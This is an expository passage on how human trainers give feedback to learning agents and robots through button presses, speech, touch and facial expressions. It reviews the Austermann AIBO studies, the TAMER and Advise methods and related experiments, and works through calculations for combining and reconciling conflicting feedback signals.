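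With keys, instructions were almost twice as accurate as judgements, and people gave them more often. The instruction group also gave higher ratings when asked how well the agent had followed their advice, but that result is weak. Its p-value was 0.1146, and Bignold and colleagues counted it as significant by setting their threshold at exactly that number. The difference in accuracy is far too large to be chance, but it may have more to do with timing than with people's judgement. Participants had half a second per step to respond. The best direction in Mountain Car rarely changes from one step to the next, so a late "left" is usually still right, but a late "disagree" applies to an action the trainer hadn't seen. If the agent picks at random among its three actions and only one is right, a judgement that arrives one step late is correct only about 56 per cent of the time.

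Trainers therefore did better with instructions in both experiments, though instructions allowed more possible messages only in the spoken one. In the keyboard experiment, both groups had two keys and could send at most 1 bit per press. The instruction group gained the chance to act before a mistake instead of after it, which fits the way people already misuse reward buttons to give hints.

Krening and Feigh's participants said their frustration depended on whether the agent made them feel powerless, whether they could understand its choices, how complicated the feedback was to give, and whether the agent acted on it immediately. On most of these factors, an agent that turns left when told "left" does better than one that responds to "that is a bad idea" by changing a probability for later, however well the second agent learns. Some of the frustration may also have come from misheard criticism,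 since free speech is harder to recognise than four fixed words.

A designer can improve how the agent responds to feedback without changing the channel. The arm could stop when the trainer presses the negative button, or back away from the laptop when she says "too close". This resembles the undo behaviour that Thomaz and colleagues proposed for Sophie, and it would work equally well with button presses and spoken remarks.

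These experiments compared judgements with instructions. Neither experiment let people name the feature they were judging, so they don't show whether trainers would find it more satisfying to say "passing over the laptop is bad" than to press a button. The higher rating for expressiveness in the salad experiment suggests that they might, but the people who gave that rating could type anything, including instructions.

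## What happens when trainers have both channels

*Learning to Understand Multimodal Commands and Feedback for Human-Robot Interaction* (Austermann, 2010) describes a pilot study that comes closest to directly testing whether trainers use button presses, speech or both when a robot accepts either. Four participants told AIBO, a robot dog, which of four coloured bricks to push onto which sheet of paper, and praised or criticised it as it worked. A hidden operator steered the robot and made it miss bricks, walk the wrong way or lie down during the task.

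Each participant worked under three rules, in varying order. Under the touch rule, they had to touch the head sensor for praise and the back sensor for criticism, so the sensors worked like two buttons. Under another rule, they chose their own signals in advance and had to keep to them. All four participants chose signals that included speech. Under the free rule, they could use speech, gestures and touch however they liked.

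| Rule | Rewards given | As instructed | With something added | Replaced by something else | Good actions that drew feedback | Bad actions that drew feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch only | 44 | 19 | 17 | 8 | 34.7% | 80.5% |
| Own fixed signals | 48 | 23 | 18 | 7 | 37.6% | 86.3% |
| Free | 49 | – | – | – | 47.9% | 96.4% |

Under the touch rule, most of the additions and replacements were speech. A program that read only the sensors would have received 36 of the 44 verdicts, and it would have missed what people added to 17 of those 36.

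People gave more feedback when they were free to choose how to give it. When participants used their own fixed signals, which already included speech, feedback rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points over touch. It rose by about another 10 points when they no longer had to stick to those signals. Being able to vary the signal may matter more than being able to speak, but the evidence is weak because the study had only four participants, all male graduate students, and no significance test. An operator controlled the robot, so the study also can't show whether the extra feedback would have helped it learn.

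The participants found free feedback by far the most natural, rating it 4.75 out of 5 and touch 1.65. (The 1.65 may be a misprint, since four whole-number ratings can't average to it.) For a real service robot, however, they rated their own fixed signals slightly higher than free feedback, at 4.0 against 3.5. Two of them said they wouldn't want to praise a robot for just doing its job, which may be why participants gave so little feedback on good actions. To avoid this in her later studies, Austermann presented the task as teaching.

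### What people use when they can choose

In the next study, ten people taught AIBO to play simple games on a projected board, such as finding pairs of matching cards, and to obey six spoken commands. They could speak to the robot, gesture or touch it, and they believed it was learning from them. The robot could already play the games and made some bad moves by design, so Austermann knew whether to expect positive or negative feedback after each move.

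Of the 2,409 rewards people gave the robot, 78.37 per cent were speech, 20.92 per cent touch and 0.71 per cent gestures. These shares understate how often people touched the robot, because Austermann counted each utterance separately, including repetitions, but counted several touches in a row as one reward. While the robot waited for feedback, people gave an average of 3.43 rewards per move. If a fifth of those were touches, people gave about 2.7 utterances and 0.7 touches per move, so they may have touched the robot after as many as seven moves in ten. Most people seem to have used both channels together. Speech made up between 52 and 98 per cent of each person's rewards.

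The participants used an average of 12.3 different phrases for praise and 13.4 for criticism. One person used only two phrases, while another had 30 for praise and 28 for criticism. Even so, a person's six most frequent phrases of each kind covered 88.73 per cent of their spoken feedback, so a small personal word table would catch most of it. A shared table would do worse, especially for praise. Eight of the ten participants used the Japanese word for "wrong" more than any other criticism, but no phrase of praise was among everyone's six most frequent.

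When people couldn't easily judge a move, they gave less feedback and were less certain about it. In Connect Four, where a player has to line up four pieces, they said things like "not really good" or "Is this good?". A trainer with two buttons can express that doubt only by pressing neither. A program that turned "Is this good?" into +1 would also lose the doubt.

Austermann's third study compared AIBO with a humanoid robot the size of an eight-year-old. Sixteen employees of a robotics laboratory each taught one of the two robots to do household tasks in a simulated living room. Five of the six people who taught AIBO used touch as feedback, compared with one of the ten who taught the humanoid. The probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is about 0.008 (Fisher's exact test). Austermann suggests that people carried their habit of stroking dogs over to AIBO. The share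 of touch in the AIBO games is therefore a poor guide to how often someone would press a sensor on a robot arm.

What people said also depended on the robot. With the humanoid, 53 per cent of the spoken feedback was personal, such as "thank you", compared with 25 per cent with AIBO, where people more often commented on the performance. The humanoid's trainers also explained more of their criticism over time. In the first five minutes, 27 per cent of it included an explanation, such as "That is not a toy car, it is a ball", compared with 75 per cent in the last five minutes. The robot made few mistakes by then, so the later figure is based on little data. If the trend is real, trainers who can speak may begin by only judging and give reasons later, unlike the teachers in the coloured-shapes game, who named features early and turned to praise as the learner improved.

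### Recognising approval from several signals

Austermann used the recordings of the AIBO games to test how well a program can tell approval from disapproval. The program first grouped similar utterances and similar tones of voice without transcribing them, and sorted touches by sensor and duration. It then learned how strongly each group was linked to approval and to disapproval, using the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of how animals learn associations:

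ΔV = αβ(λ − V_all)

V is the strength of the link between one signal and, for example, approval, and ΔV is the change in that strength. V_all is the combined strength of the signals. λ is 1 if the robot's move deserved approval and 0 if it didn't, and α and β are learning rates. As in TAMER's update, all the signals share a single prediction error.

Because signals share the error, a reliable signal keeps others from being learned, which is called blocking. Suppose that αβ is 0.3 and that a trainer says "there you go" for the first time after a good move. With no other signal, the phrase gains a strength of 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3. If she also strokes the robot's head, and that signal already has a strength of 0.8, the phrase gains only 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06. Austermann considers blocking useful because it keeps the program from learning irrelevant chatter, such as a long explanation that a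 user adds after a reliable "yes" or "no". Suppressing the explanation does no harm if the program only needs a verdict, but for a robot that has to learn reward weights, the explanation may be the most valuable part.

After each move, the program adds up the strengths of everything it has recognised and chooses the verdict with the larger total. It also treats the absence of speech or touch as a signal. If a user strokes the robot only in praise, the program takes the absence of touch as evidence of criticism, which could mislead it when the user's hands are full.

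In *Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks*, Austermann and Yamada explain that the program learns these strengths separately for each user because people rely on speech, tone and touch to different degrees. Fixed weights would suit some users better than others.

| Signals the program used | Moves classified correctly | Standard deviation between users |
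|---|---|---|
| Speech, without tone | 83.53% | 8.30 |
| Tone of voice | 84.27% | 8.57 |
| Touch | 88.17% | 11.77 |
| All three | 95.97% | 3.30 |

A program that always guessed "approval" would have been right about 55 per cent of the time. The good result for tone fits Knierim and colleagues' argument for using prosody as an extra signal. If the three signals made independent errors, a simple majority vote would be right about 94 per cent of the time, so the combined result is roughly as expected.

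The advantage over touch alone is less certain than it appears in the table. Austermann reports a p-value of 0.0514, but her test statistic gives that value only for a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.10. A simpler version with only speech and touch reached 90.33 per cent, and three of the ten users already had perfect scores with it. Adding tone and refining the training helped mainly the users whose speech and touches were hard to classify. This may be the best reason to combine channels, since a designer usually cares more about the users a system fails than about average performance.

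The test had favourable conditions, since users wore a microphone on their clothes and the program learned from each user's own examples. The test measured only how well the program recognised verdicts, not whether a robot could learn a task from them.

### Two comparisons without speech

Adding a channel could distract trainers from the one they already have. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues tested this in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using facial expressions in place of speech. Visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam trained a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario by pressing two keys. The researchers told some of them that the agent would also learn from their faces, although only the key presses trained it. In the 498 sessions analysed, people who believed their faces counted pressed the keys about as often as the others.

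The cameras did pick up useful information. A neural network used two seconds of video around each key press to classify the press as positive or negative. It was right 66 per cent of the time for people who knew only about the keys, and 70 per cent for those who had been told to use their faces. In groups that also saw a leaderboard of their friends' or relatives' scores, the figures were 73 and 78 per cent. The network was tested on people who were not in its training data. However, it only had to classify moments when someone had pressed a key. A real system would also have to detect when a smile has nothing to do with the agent, just as one using a microphone would have to detect remarks meant for someone else.

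Li and colleagues then replayed the sessions with the network's guesses in place of the key presses. In the three groups where the guesses were least accurate, the agents did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the best group, they scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that received the correct sign every time. Agents did even better with the original feedback, which also reflected how many times a trainer had pressed and how much credit each step deserved. These agents recovered from a drop in performance midway through training, while agents with only the signs did not. This is some evidence that the strength of feedback matters as well as its sign, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of presses from that of the division of credit.

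In *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* (Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer, 2025), 33 people used on-screen options to teach a robot arm to play minigolf. One group could only mark which of two strokes they preferred, or that they liked both or neither. The other group could also mark a stroke as an example to follow or avoid, change the speed, control how much the robot experimented, return to a saved stroke, or guide the arm by hand. The median number of hits out of 80 strokes was 5 in the first group and 26.5 in the second. The second group was also more satisfied.

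This large difference can't all come from richer evaluation, because the speed slider changed the movement directly and loading a saved stroke undid bad learning. People's rankings of the controls were also a poor guide to usefulness. They ranked marking a stroke as an example highest, yet its use had no measurable relation to hits. They ranked the control over experimentation lowest, although reducing experimentation was associated with slightly more hits. Only two people guided the arm by hand and submitted the result. A trainer who has both a microphone and buttons may likewise ignore one or prefer the one that helps less.

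Neither experiment tested speech. Li and colleagues' result suggests that inviting a second kind of feedback doesn't necessarily reduce button presses. But a facial expression takes less thought than a sentence, so a trainer searching for words may well press less often.

### Combining a press and a remark

The simplest way to combine two signals is to add their scores. TAMER already does this when a trainer presses more than once, since each step's label is the sum of the credit from all the presses. If the trainer of the mug-carrying arm presses the positive button (+1) and says "good" (+0.8), the trip scores 1.8, though she may not like it any better than the last one, which scored 1 because she only pressed the button. Averaging the two scores gives 0.9 and avoids most of this problem.

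Counting each signal as a separate vote causes a similar error. If a trainer is right 80 per cent of the time, Advise calculates from three approvals that the move is 98 per cent likely to be right. But if she strokes the robot once and says "good" twice about the same move, she has expressed one opinion three times, and the probability should stay at 80 per cent. Since AIBO's trainers gave more than three rewards per move, this error could be common. A program should merge everything the trainer does after one action into a single verdict before counting it, as Austermann's does.

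A program can merge the signals according to their reliability. Let C₁ be the probability that a press conveys what the trainer meant, and C₂ the same for the sign of a remark. If both verdicts are equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent, then

log-odds that she is pleased = ± ln(C₁ / (1 − C₁)) ± ln(C₂ / (1 − C₂))

with a plus for a positive signal and a minus for a negative one. Suppose presses are right 95 per cent of the time and remarks 85 per cent. A press then has a weight of 2.94 and a remark 1.73. If both are positive, the total is 4.68, which means a 99 per cent probability that she is pleased.

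With these fixed weights, a remark can never override a press, so the program's best guess always matches the button and is right 95 per cent of the time, the same as with the button alone. The remark still helps the program estimate how likely that guess is to be right. To guess differently from the button, the program would need a third signal, such as tone of voice, or a separate confidence for each remark.

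Another option is to take the sign of the feedback from the button press and the feature it refers to from the remark. This works well for remarks such as "the mug's over the laptop again", which a sentiment analyser may score as neutral. A negative press makes it clear that the remark is a complaint about the mug's position over the laptop. The press also shows when the fault occurred more precisely than the remark does.

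The gain is easy to calculate for the two-fault trip, where a remark can mean "laptop", "speed" or "fine". The calculation assumes that 5 per cent of presses are wrong and that the system interprets 80 per cent of remarks correctly, with its errors split evenly between the other two meanings.

| Signal | Bits per trip | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.71 | 3.9 |
| Remark | 0.62 | 2.7 |
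| Both | 1.02 | 4.4 |

The combined figure is less than the sum of the other two because both signals show whether anything was wrong. The rates assume ten-second trips, one-second presses and four-second remarks, with the trainer pressing while she speaks.

### When the press says good and the transcript says bad

Suppose the arm carries the mug slowly across the desk and clips a corner of the laptop. The trainer presses the positive button, but the transcript reads "that was bad", with a sentiment score of −0.8.

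Adding the scores gives 0.2. If a TAMER agent with a learning rate of 0.2 had predicted 0.9 for this trip, its prediction drops to 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.9) = 0.76, even though the trainer pressed "good". A score of 0.2 would be right if she had found the trip barely acceptable, but here it comes from two contradictory reports, and the program can't tell which is correct.

Weighting by reliability represents this better. The log-odds are 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21, so the probability that she is pleased is 77 per cent. If she approves of 70 per cent of all trips, it rises to 89 per cent. The wording matters too, because "that was bad" is very close to "that wasn't bad". If the system gets the sign of this phrase right only 60 per cent of the time, the probability is 93 per cent, even without assuming that she usually approves.

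The program can also ask her when the press and the remark disagree, which happens after 18.5 per cent of trips with the reliabilities above. If it asks only then and always understands the answer, its errors fall from 5 per cent of trips to the 0.75 per cent where both signals are wrong in the same way. Comparing the two channels is an easy way to find misheard remarks, but it requires the trainer to use both, and some people will find a question after every fifth or sixth trip tiresome.

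A button press and a spoken remark can conflict and both be right. Suppose an agent carries a mug over the corner of the trainer's laptop. She presses the button for approval, but the transcript of her remark reads "the laptop was bad". She may have liked the trip as a whole but objected to the mug passing over the laptop. A program that uses the press to decide whether she approved, and the remark to decide what she was judging, would wrongly conclude that she likes having the mug over her laptop. It should use that rule only when the remark has no clear sentiment of its own.

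The regression on reward weights can keep both judgements if it applies each to its own target. It uses one weight for an ordinary trip, which applies every time, and another for the laptop. The press counts as a score of +10 for the sum of the two weights, and the remark as −10 for the laptop weight alone. With a starting variance of 25 for each weight and a noise variance of 25 for each score, the estimates are +6 for an ordinary trip and −2 for the laptop. The remark alone would have put the laptop at −5, so the press makes the laptop's estimate less negative but doesn't turn it positive. Under these estimates, she would still prefer a trip that avoids the laptop.

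A fixed priority rule would lose one of the judgements. In Beierling and colleagues' interface, marking a stroke as an example to follow removes an earlier mark labelling it as one to avoid. That is sensible when both marks concern the same thing, but here it would erase the complaint about the laptop.

#### Using presses to check and teach the speech channel

The rate of agreement also shows whether speech recognition is getting worse. If presses are right with probability C₁ and the two channels agree on a share A of trips, the reliability of the remarks is

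C₂ = (A − (1 − C₁)) / (2C₁ − 1)

If C₁ is 0.95 and the two signals agree on 81.5 per cent of trips, C₂ is 0.85. If agreement falls to 70 per cent after someone moves the microphone, C₂ has fallen to about 0.72. The calculation requires no transcription, but it is valid only if both signals concern the same trip and presses are as reliable as before. It would also count the mixed judgement about the laptop as an error.

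A program can use button presses to learn what a trainer's phrases mean. Li and colleagues trained their network this way, with key presses as labels for faces. For speech, the program could count how often each transcribed phrase comes with each button. If "that was bad" comes with the positive button nine times out of ten, the program can treat it as praise from this trainer, whether the cause is her accent or a recogniser that keeps missing the "n't" in "wasn't". Since AIBO's trainers relied on a few favourite phrases, a table of these counts could fill up quickly. Blocking would interfere, because a program that can already rely on the press learns little about the phrase. Austermann's program deals with this by separately learning which signals occur together, so that a new phrase can take on the meaning of a familiar touch. The table may still work poorly for remarks made without a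 press, because a trainer who has just pressed "good" has no need to say it and may talk about something else.
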